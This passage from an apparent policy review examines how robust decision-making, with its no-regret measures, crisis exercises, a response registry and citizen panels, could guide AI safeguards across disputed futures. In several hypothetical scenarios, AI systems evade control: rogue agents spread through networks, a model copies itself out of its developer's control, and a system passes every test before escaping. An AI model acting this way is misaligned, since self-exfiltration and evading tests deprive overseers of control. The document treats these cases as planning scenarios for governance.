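|---|---|---|
| Lake, full description | 11.25 of 12 | 3.6 |
| Electricity market, full description | 28 of 29 | 2.8 |
| Electricity market, brief description | 8 of 29 | 6.1 |

All the final programs passed the tests. Most of the corrections to the lake model concerned its code. In one attempt, the AI sampled natural pollution from an incorrectly programmed distribution and searched for the lake's tipping point in the wrong range. In the electricity market, it failed to accept some bids in full when the rules required it. Pei and colleagues warn that such programs can run without crashing and still give wrong results. Newer AI models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

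The result for the brief description is more worrying for a citizen panel. The AI at first found none of the eight deep uncertainties on the researchers' list, which are the quantities an exploratory model most needs to vary. It could hardly have guessed exactly what the researchers had in mind. They supplied the missing details in later prompts, but only because they already had a complete description to compare with. A panel on AI would have no agreed description, because the skeptics and the concerned experts would each correct the model in a different direction.

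Pei and colleagues also suggest that an AI could propose the perspectives of groups who cannot take part. This might remind a panel of groups it had overlooked, but those groups have not agreed to what the AI says on their behalf. A panel on AI safeguards would have another reason to be careful, because the company that supplies its modelling assistant might be one it wants to regulate.

### Who took part and who reported the results

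Some of the projects can reveal much more about agreement than others. The table below omits Workman and colleagues' design because nobody took part in it.

| Project | Who took part | Futures compared | Options compared | Evidence of agreement despite different expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado River | States, the federal government and other stakeholders | 23,508 | Four packages | Some: action on low-regret measures |
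| Monterrey | Agencies, companies, campaign groups, universities, the utility | Varied climate, technology and demand | Many local proposals | Some: a plan without the disputed aqueduct |
| The Hague, officials | One city's policymakers and civil servants | A list of events and trends | Interventions they proposed | Little: no opposing camps |
| The Hague, students | Students in assigned roles | 100 | 16 combinations | None: the conflict was part of a game |
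| American forums | Members of the public | Local hazards | Responses to those hazards | None: the reported gains were in learning and interest |
| Polish assembly | 52 residents | None | Proposals from experts and members | Unclear: no record of earlier views |

The two projects with the best evidence of agreement involved officials and organised interests. The residents in Poland also agreed, but without comparing futures. None of these projects combined lay citizens, real opponents and a systematic test across futures, and a citizen panel on AI would need all three.

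The wider literature has a similar gap. Moallemi and colleagues reviewed 50 projects from 26 countries in which researchers worked with other people on decisions under uncertainty. Eleven projects mainly developed new analytical methods, and in ten of those the researchers either involved a narrow range of people, often experts, or did not discuss whom they involved. In another 17 projects, researchers made more effort to include citizens and local communities. Only six of the 50 concentrated on putting decisions into practice.

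Moallemi and colleagues write that participants can settle their differences in most circumstances, and they cite flood planning in Shanghai as an example of resolving contested priorities. Their review cannot establish how often this happens, because they rated each project's intended impact and did not measure its results. They found 36 of the 50 projects through a systematic search and then added the other 14 on their own suggestion. David Groves, who co-wrote the review with Molina-Perez and others, is also first author of a Costa Rican project on cutting carbon emissions that the review presents as a good example. People who run a project know it best, but they are also likely to remember the workshops that went well.

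Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, find that practical use of the methods remains limited, though planners might be expected to use them widely if they reliably produced agreement. They attribute the limited use partly to the lack of a catalogue of available tools, which they set out to provide. Führer argues that the field has a more basic weakness because it concentrates on analysis and pays no attention to how the parties reach a decision. If so, better software alone would not solve the problem.

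A convincing test would ask participants before and after the process how likely they think each future is and which policy they prefer. If the method works as its supporters claim, participants should move closer together on the policy while still disagreeing about how likely each future is. If their forecasts also converge, ordinary persuasion may explain the agreement. The test would also need a comparison group that discusses the same policies for as long, without comparing futures, to show whether the method achieves more than a well-run conversation. This would be affordable for a weekend assembly, but not for planning across a river basin.

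### Why water is an easier case than AI

The parties on the Colorado had a model that the bureau already used for planning, and records of river flow to put into it. They could disagree about future rainfall and still accept the same calculation of how a given amount of rain would affect Lake Mead. The two camps in the AI dispute don't have a shared model like this.

A panel on AI would also find it harder to agree on a measure of failure. The Colorado analysis defined a plan's regret as the additional water that would have kept Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Anyone can check the lake's level, so an environmental group and a farmers' association would calculate the same number. The 1922 agreement had also settled how much water the upstream states must let through. The AI panel would have to decide for itself how bad a catastrophe is compared with years of lost progress.

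Water managers can add conservation programmes and treatment plants one at a time as a reservoir falls. If they build one plant too many, they waste only the money spent on that plant. Some AI safeguards can also be added gradually. For example, a government can begin with incident reporting and add inspectors later. A long pause in AI development does not allow this gradual approach, because rival developers would have to stop as well.

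The disagreement about the future was also narrower. Everyone on the Colorado could accept that droughts happen, because the river had already had bad ones. Human extinction from AI has no such precedent. The states also must keep sharing one river, under a federal agency that helps them resolve disputes. Rival AI developers in different countries have no equivalent arrangement.

On the Colorado, the two camps agreed most easily on measures they both already liked, and the choice of more drastic ones still depended on how likely a severe decline was. AI policy could well follow the same pattern, with the camps agreeing on reporting rules and still arguing over a pause. But stopping at the shared measures is more dangerous with AI if the concerned experts are right. A reservoir that falls too low can refill, and its managers can try a stronger plan in the next drought. People who expect the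 first serious failure of an AI system to be irreversible have much less reason to accept a plan that becomes strict only after something goes wrong.

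## Studies and exercises that look for robust AI policies

Several groups have looked for AI measures that people with different expectations could all accept, like those that water users on the Colorado River found. Most used workshops, expert judgement or crisis games.

### Policies that suit any timeline

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. By AGI they mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expect some investments to help whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. For governments, these are investments in technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Other policies suit only one forecast. Strict safety requirements in the near term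 make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is some way off.

They reached this division by argument, without running the policies through a model. The argument for planning around short timelines is that preparing too late seems worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that prepared early will have hired specialists and built testing facilities sooner than necessary, but can still use them.

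The argument against early rules is that they also do harm, which is harder to see. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and limits on open-source development concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules can also hinder defensive uses of AI and deter research, and nobody can count the projects that never started. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument that some mistakes are worse than others could justify almost any spending on precaution, since its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

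They look for actions that are useful either way, but they also advise governments to base security policies on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is far worse than building test facilities too early. This argument from unequal mistakes is convincing for test facilities, which are fairly cheap, but much less so for a strict licensing scheme.

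The measures that suit "any" timeline are least reliable on the shortest timelines, which most worry the concerned camp, because much of this preparation would come too late. Sarma and colleagues note that some heads of leading AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. They concede that many of the preparations they describe might not be ready by then, so they recommend that governments start immediately with whatever they can do quickly.

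A timeline also leaves out how dangerous AGI would be. Sarma and colleagues want government support for AI research to continue whatever the timeline. In the worked comparison's manageable future, where ordinary precautions are enough, that would probably be a good investment. In the severe future, where people struggle to control AI systems, it could make matters worse by speeding up progress. A policy can therefore be robust to uncertainty about when AGI will arrive but not to uncertainty about whether people can control it.

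### Which measures recur

Other groups considered danger as well as timing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a workshop that a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government held in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five futures for 2030. In the mildest, AI progress stalls. Three others involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. One has several controllable systems, another has a single controllable one, and the third has at least one that nobody can control.

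The report divides possible responses into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most or all of these futures, and "necessary bets", which address the worst outcomes of particular ones. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may have to start on both at once instead of following the conventional approach, which is to carry out the first kind and only prepare the second. Otherwise, a bet might not be ready when governments need it. They call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" compared with the stakes. A skeptic would dispute this for some of the bets.

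The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants disagreed about timelines, and some thought AGI was too vague to plan around, but they broadly agreed that "no-regrets" preparation was valuable. The federation then drew up six policy options, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse.

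A third list comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues consider how the United States should prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. The table compares these three lists with the recommendations of Sarma and colleagues. "Yes" means the source recommends the measure without tying it to one future.

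| Measure | Sarma and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Federation of American Scientists | Fist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International coordination | Yes | Yes | Yes, with allies | Yes |
| Planning for emergencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical expertise and testing capacity in government | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking what AI systems can do | Yes | For some futures | Yes | Yes |
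| Reporting or monitoring of incidents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resilience to attacks and accidents | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Power to halt or license the most capable systems | No | For some futures | No | Preparation only |

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject catastrophe estimates as a basis for policy, also favour several of the measures in the table. Their support is better evidence of agreement across the dispute than another list from people who plan for AGI would be. The four lists are not independent, because their authors draw on much of the same literature and RAND experts took part in the Washington meeting.

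Some policies that look harmless to one government would worry another. Fist and colleagues consider extending the American lead over China low-regret, because it would allow more time to manage risks and strengthen the United States in negotiations. Chinese officials would probably disagree, as would Americans who expect a wider lead to intensify the race. Cass-Beggs and da Mota instead recommend building a shared understanding of AI risks with rival powers.

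### National strategies built on resilience

RAND researchers Mazarr and Agachi (2025) looked for robustness in whole national strategies. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, they surveyed existing strategy documents and set out six archetypal strategies. They also identified several no-regret steps that could be the foundation of a comprehensive strategy. A government could presumably take these steps before choosing among the archetypes.

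Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a single strategy in which the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win or slow the race to AGI. This might make war less likely by reducing what either side could gain from being first. They model the strategy on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

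The strategy avoids the argument over whether to accelerate or pause, but it assumes that resilience can offset whatever advantage the first country to develop AGI gains. It also assumes that resilience would help if the danger came from an AI system that no country controls, a situation for which the Cold War is a poor guide.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience by comparing four futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and misuse destroy different shares of them. A country that loses the race to advanced AI could still end up better off than the winner if it suffered less damage afterwards. Resilience is useful in all four futures, and more valuable when incidents are more severe.

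Jackson chose futures between "radical abundance" and cataclysm, so this conclusion does not cover human extinction. Other studies leave out the mildest futures. For example, the European think tank CFG concludes in *Advanced AI possible futures* that there is no "business-as-usual scenario", because even wider use of existing AI would transform society. Either omission can change which safeguard looks best, as in the worked comparison. Cass-Beggs and da Mota were more careful and kept a future in which progress stalls to mark one end of the range, though they thought it unlikely.

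### Rehearsing an AI crisis

RAND has also run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI" with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Girven, one of the RAND researchers involved, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how an exercise works. Ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, meet for two hours without preparation. In many runs they play senior members of the US National Security Council. A facilitator presents a crisis, and the players discuss what it means and advise the president. A second turn brings new information. Notetakers record which judgements the players tried to make, which capabilities they wished they had, and which response plans they wanted written beforehand.

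In the game "Robot Insurgency", a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer networks. Across four runs, players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of these responses were incompatible. They asked for three things to be prepared in advance: a way to analyse AI systems quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

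*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI, with no attack in the scenario. American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and what it would mean if China got there first.

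Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. All the players had the same briefing, so the policies they favored seem to have come from their prior beliefs and priorities.

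Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, found much the same in ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Recommendations depended on judgements such as whether AI transforms biological threats or only makes existing ones somewhat worse, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them.

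The players did not use robust decision-making, so these results don't show that it would fail for AI. Each group looked for a response to one future and did not test a policy across many. Smith and colleagues leave judging which policies are best and comparing the scenarios to later work.

The disagreements also differ in how long they would last. Investigators may be able to identify the source of a cyberattack within days, and players who had argued about China and terrorists could then agree. A government could not learn as quickly whether being first to AGI brings a lasting advantage. Better intelligence would help far more with disputes about the source of an attack than with disputes about the value of being first.

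Players did want similar capabilities in the three scenarios. They asked for ways to check a company's technical claims in "Two Moonshots", to analyse an unknown AI system in "Robot Insurgency", and to detect outbreaks early in "Viral Uplift". In each case they wanted to find out quickly what was happening, which fits the support for tracking and technical expertise in the table. But these requests don't show what players would give up to get the capabilities, and that was not one of the three questions the exercises were designed to answer.

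### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha wants to apply robust decision-making to the safety policies of leading AI developers. Each developer writes its own policy, and these policies focus on preventing accidents. If prevention failed, companies and governments might not discuss a joint response until a crisis was under way. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

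Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating members chooses a set of scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for every relevant scenario. It states what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
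4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios and better plans.

In the escaped-model scenario, a cloud company might promise that within an hour it would suspend the accounts running the model. The authority might discover that the developer's plan relies on keeping those accounts open to study the model. The two companies could resolve this conflict without agreeing on how likely an escape is.

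The registry would reward good plans, for example with lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company might also post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred. Such penalties could have strengthened the voluntary pause commitments discussed earlier.

Bonds work less well when people disagree about probabilities. A company that puts the chance that a $100 million bond will be triggered at 0.12% would expect to lose at most $120,000 on it, apart from the cost of tying up the money. It might sign readily and prepare very little. The drills and audits would therefore matter more than the bond, because they would expose a company that had filed a plan it could not carry out.

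### Models of the race to AGI

The registry is a proposal, and Mengesha did not test any policy against simulated futures. No one else appears to have applied the full cycle of robust decision-making to AI safeguards either.

Researchers have built smaller mathematical models of parts of the problem. One, from RAND, lets policymakers compare strategies in a race to AGI. Each side decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, such as losing control of the system. The results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a later set of models that includes risks that accumulate during the race, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

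Exploratory modelling would be useful here because the results differ. An analyst could vary the size of the first-mover advantage and the speed at which risk accumulates, then map where cooperation becomes each side's best choice. A panel would see which disagreements affect the case for a pause, although it would still have to judge which part of the map describes the real world.

### Whether the recurring measures are robust or only cheap

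Given the procedures behind the lists, it is reasonable to suspect that these measures recur only because they have few drawbacks. Fist and colleagues required every recommendation to have few drawbacks, or to bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. They also ruled out measures that would slow the spread of existing AI, put careful countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. These rules would exclude a pause by one country, and probably most licensing schemes, before anyone compared their results across futures.

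RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* draws on interviews and five tabletop exercises to identify actions that companies and civil society can take under existing law and market conditions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, by contrast, did not limit their list to what is politically feasible, and theirs is the only one of the four in the table that includes preparing an enforceable moratorium on superintelligence. The options a group excludes at the start may therefore explain much of the agreement.

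Some of the measures recur because they cost little. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year. That would total about $2 billion by 2050, before discounting, and would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a single $100 billion accident by two percentage points. Someone who thinks AI can't cause extinction could still accept that calculation.

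Other measures on the lists are expensive. Protecting power grids and hospitals from cyberattacks and improving surveillance for new diseases could each cost many billions. People support these measures because they also protect against criminals, hostile governments and natural pandemics. The popular measures therefore all have a low net cost in mild futures, because they either cost little or bring other benefits.

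A no-regret measure is worth adopting, but it may not be enough to make a policy robust. Suppose that more government expertise raises the scores of light rules in the worked comparison from 90, 70 and 0 to 91, 71 and 10. Nobody has a reason to refuse the added expertise, however likely they think a catastrophe is, because it improves the result in every future. But light rules would still score 70 points less than the long pause in the severe future and fail any reasonable pass mark there, so the policy would still not be robust.

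The lists include no estimate of how much their measures would achieve in the severe future. "Robot Insurgency" gives some reason to doubt that they would achieve much, since many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue AI agents had spread as far as in the scenario. The crisis was invented, but the players formed this judgement while trying to respond to it.

The best reply to the critic is that some cheap measures make expensive ones work better. In the worked comparison, false alarms quickly used up the budget for the prepared pause, and good testing could reduce them. But this benefit depends on whether a government is willing to act on the test results. If the skeptics and the concerned camp both fund a testing office but disagree about what should follow a bad result, they will still have to settle that dispute when the office reports one.

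### When a pause or a licence could be robust

Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst result, and can accept several lost years of progress, could reasonably call the long pause in the worked comparison robust, because it met a pass mark of 45 in every future. It fell short of 60 in both milder futures, so it would not be robust for someone who set the pass mark there.

That result also depends on the assumption that rival developers would stop. Countries that distrust each other would need a way to check compliance, such as technology that shows how a data centre is using its chips without revealing trade secrets. According to Fist and colleagues, barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology by some optimistic measures, and none of it is mature. Funding more of this work would cost little, and without the technology a pause is unlikely to be robust for anyone.

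Fist and colleagues want governments to prepare for what they call pacing. Under pacing, companies would move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI if automated AI research crossed an agreed danger threshold. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they propose preparing for it partly because it would be impossible without preparation.

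A licence could be less burdensome than a pause if it applied only above a high capability threshold. In the slow future, few systems would reach the threshold, so the licence would change little. In the manageable future, many systems would reach it without being dangerous. Suppose the licence scored 88 in the slow future, 65 in the manageable one and 60 in the severe one. With a pass mark of 60, it would pass in all three. A panel member who fears that licensing would leave power with a few approved companies might deduct 20 points in the two fast-progress futures, lowering the manageable score to 45 and the severe score to 40. The licence would then pass only in the slow future, where it would have little effect.

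The two assessments use the same forecasts, so better evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement. Agreement on broad goals might not either. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity needs a form of coexistence with AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Supporters of a licence could accept those aims because they fear losing control to AI systems, and opponents could accept them because they fear losing it to the licensed companies.

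One recommendation from the Ottawa workshop is close to a licence. Developers would need authorisation to build systems above a capability threshold, and nobody could build AGI until a legitimate process had found its risks tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would have scientists estimate a system's risks and benefits, and a political process, ideally involving citizens, decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits. The skeptics and the concerned camp would still dispute the scientists' estimate, and could differ widely on whether a system was within the accepted level of risk.

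## Citizen panels on AI and how one could test safeguards across futures

Governments and universities have often asked ordinary people what they think about AI. But no organiser appears to have asked a panel how much danger it would accept from a powerful AI system, or which safeguards would still work if the panel's expectations proved wrong.

### What citizen panels on AI have discussed

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 completed a survey and 177 offered to attend. The organisers drew the 40 members from those volunteers, weighting by age, sex, education and politics. Members heard from experts and two national politicians, voted on which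 issues mattered most, and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and a task force against cybercrime.

In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents from the region were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and roughly two in five chose preventing dangerous AI as one of their two priorities for Swiss policy. Yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals deals with catastrophe. The closest is a request in the preamble to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. Members may have thought that a small country could do little about runaway AI, or they may have heard too little about it to make a proposal. The agenda had no session for comparing futures, and the published account includes no discussion of probabilities.

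The Belgian government convened 60 citizens for three weekends in early 2024. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, reports that they were asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on for the next five years. The panel produced nine key messages, on subjects such as work, education, deepfakes and the environment. It wanted global agreements on AI, citing those on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents, and wanted people to keep ultimate responsibility in war. None of the messages concerns extinction or AI systems escaping control.

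The Belgian panel used a forecast, an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would change about 60% of jobs and eliminate 7%. The panel did not discuss the probability of catastrophe or compare futures. But without being asked, members did a small stress test of one of their own proposals. They noticed that global agreements might slow European AI development while other powers carried on, so they suggested that willing countries start an agreement and let others join later.

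The Global AI Dialogues involved 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia in 2024. The two scenarios that Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags refer to in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* are two technologies, generative AI and the automated processing of faces, and each group discussed only one. Groups of mostly four to seven people picked one of three preset topics and a "what if" question, such as what would happen if police adopted facial processing. They mapped the consequences, voted for the most significant ones, and judged how likely and serious these were. They then described a desirable future and worked backwards to the measures needed to reach it.

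Participants in these dialogues therefore routinely considered likelihood, but it was the likelihood of consequences from using a particular technology. The risks that groups identified for facial processing included misuse, errors, lost rights, and economic and environmental harm, but not catastrophe. Working backwards from one good future is also almost the reverse of robust decision-making, because a measure can be essential for reaching that future but useless in all others.

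### Partial tests of safeguards by lay people

Surveys come closest to having lay people test an AI safeguard. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which people read short stories, set five years ahead, about harm from generative AI in the American media. They rated how severe, plausible and widespread each harm was, and how much it affected vulnerable people, before and after a transparency policy was introduced. In the 2025 study, lay people read such stories and proposed who should do what to prevent the harm. A second group then rated the proposals.

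A panel could use the same before-and-after ratings. But the earlier work tested only one policy, transparency, and each story isolated a single harm. The results could suggest which harms transparency reduces, but not which combinations of circumstances would make it fail or whether another policy would do better.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures without estimating their likelihood. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test different policies against them. Departments have used an earlier set this way, but in exercises designed for policymakers rather than citizens.

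Other public exercises have focused on one situation or on general priorities. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a Brussels citizen jury on an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a shortage. In 2024, ai@cam, at the University of Cambridge, had 40 people discuss guardrails for AI in public services. Participants in a ranking exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) gave top priority to avoiding overreliance on poorly understood AI systems. In May 2026, California opened an online consultation to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the most popular themes as accountability for AI companies, protection from AI's demands on resources, and rules for safe use.

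No published citizen panel appears to have compared AI safeguards across several futures, although people have tried most parts of this method separately.

### Why a preference is not a judgement of robustness

Surveys already record what the public wants, so such a panel might seem unnecessary. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

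People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government control and international rules, but these gaps were about a quarter as large. Preferences varied by country. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant, and people preferred national rules. Brazilians slightly preferred letting companies regulate themselves, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

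American polls from the autumn of 2026 also found strong support for controlling AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) puts the share who think so at 64%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

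None of these respondents saw how a policy would turn out in different futures. In the seven-country experiment, people read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in each field, then chose between kinds of rules. Someone who picks "safety" may or may not still accept that choice if AI progress stalled or other countries ignored the rules. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give "only broad indicators" of how people may judge different proposals.

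People's preferences can also depend on how risky they think AI is, which is itself disputed. Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. A judgement about whether a policy is robust, however, is meant to hold even if the person making it is wrong about the risk. In the worked comparison, someone who expects the severe future may prefer the long pause and still admit that it does badly if progress is slow. Someone else may dislike required testing but agree that it does tolerably well in all three futures.

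Surveys can still help a panel find vulnerable assumptions. If people in China and the United States do not favour international rules, a safeguard that needs both governments to cooperate depends on politicians going further than their citizens want. A panel should test that safeguard in a future where the two governments do not cooperate.

### A design assembled from tested parts

A panel that could do this might have 40 members who meet for four days to make one decision, such as which safeguards the government should apply to the most capable AI systems. The table lists the steps and the closest precedent for each.

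| Step | Who does it | Where people have tried something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Write the futures | Sceptical and concerned experts, then citizens | Citizens developed a scenario in a British public dialogue on AI skills |
| Rule on what is possible | Experts from both camps | Industry stakeholders judged the feasibility of that scenario |
| Set goals and pass marks | Citizens | Officials in The Hague set goals, but no precedent is apparent for citizens setting pass marks for AI |
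| Score the safeguards | Small groups of citizens | Participants in the Global AI Dialogues judged the likelihood and impact of consequences |
| Trace the failures | Citizens, with analysts | Officials in The Hague looked for events that would upset their transport policies |
| Revise the options | Citizens, with experts | The Belgian panel revised its messages after experts criticised them |
| Vote, then vote again with a different pass mark | Citizens | No precedent is apparent |

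The two camps should each write two futures, because neither can be trusted to describe the other's fears fairly. A sceptic might describe a country that licenses AI developers, where ten years later three companies control the market and no dangerous system has ever appeared. A concerned expert might describe a system that passes every test and then evades control. Citizens would then add their own futures. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, complains that popular AI forecasts treat the public as people to protect or mobilise, and leave out what they want. There is precedent for letting citizens write all the futures. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of scenario studies, includes a group in which only non-experts wrote the scenarios.

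Experts may object to a citizen's future only if it contradicts itself or breaks a known physical or technical limit. If either group thinks a future is possible, it stays. This test is stricter than asking whether a future is "plausible", which people in the experiments often treated much like "probable". The British work on AI skills offers a rough model for this step. Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) report the public dialogue in *AI Skills for Life and Work*. The *AI skills for life and work stakeholder engagement report* covers a three-hour workshop where people from seven industries discussed topics including the feasibility of the public's scenario.

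Citizens then decide what they want to protect and how bad a result they can accept. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging values and acceptable risk, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. Stating the limits in plain words would make these decisions easier. For example, members might require that AI cause no accident that kills more than 1,000 people, and that a safeguard delay new medicines by no more than two years. A safeguard fails in any future where either limit is exceeded.

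As in the table of judgements described earlier, experts from the two camps predict the results separately, and groups of eight citizens judge them against the pass marks. Where the experts disagree, the group judges both predictions and marks the result as disputed. Every group should score every future, a lesson from the transport workshops. Four futures and three safeguards make 12 results, so scoring would take three hours at 15 minutes per result. Two extra futures from citizens would add an hour and a half.

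After scoring, each group writes down why a safeguard failed. For example, if required testing fails because testers see new models only a week before release, members can propose earlier access. The experts then predict how the revised safeguard would perform in every future, including those where the original did well, since a repair can cause new failures. Counting passes implicitly weights the futures, so members should instead look at each remaining failure and decide whether they can accept it.

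The panel votes again to check how much its recommendation depends on the pass mark. Suppose 30 of the 40 members support required testing when the longest acceptable delay for medicines is two years. The organisers then raise the limit to five years, so that the long pause also meets it, and ask members to vote again. If 28 still support testing, the choice does not depend much on that limit. If support falls to 15, the panel should publish both results and say that its members disagree about how long patients can wait.

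### Who controls the agenda

The worked comparison showed how much the result can depend on the futures, the options and the pass mark. The people who prepare a panel's material can therefore steer its result, perhaps without meaning to.

The British scenarios are a well-documented example of how organisers and experts choose a list of futures. For the original set, organisers identified five major uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. They eliminated the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. Experts who thought loss of control unlikely could have removed it at either stage. In the updated set, "Take-Off" is one of five futures and the only one on its technological path, one of three. Its weight therefore rises from a fifth to a third if analysts weight the paths equally instead of the futures.

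Whoever controls the options can have just as much influence. In the study by Barnett and colleagues, a researcher with policy expertise replaced three of the ten highest-rated harms with others that seemed more suitable for policy intervention. This was reasonable for a study meant to help policymakers, but it gave lay participants no chance to propose remedies for the harms removed. The Swiss assembly asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named its host, EPFL, among the possible recipients. Members may well have reached that view independently, but it is hard for outsiders to know when the organiser has an interest in the outcome.

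The same problem affects pass marks, the limits set on acceptable harm. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), proposes a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival. Citizens would have a similar reason to distrust a pass mark set by a company or by a ministry that wanted to attract AI investment.

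Organisers can still frame a discussion when they try to avoid doing so. The Belgian organisers opened with demonstrations of 15 AI applications instead of a formal presentation on AI and its challenges, which they thought would set a framework for the discussion. Demonstrations can show what AI already does well, but not a system that nobody can control. The organisers also left out technical explanations of how AI works because they saw citizens' expertise as social and human. During the process, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Swiss members also came to view AI more favourably. At the Harvard event, by contrast, newcomers became more worried after a talk by someone who expects extinction. Each change was in the direction of the introduction people received, but none of these studies had a comparison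 group, so the introductions may not have caused the changes.

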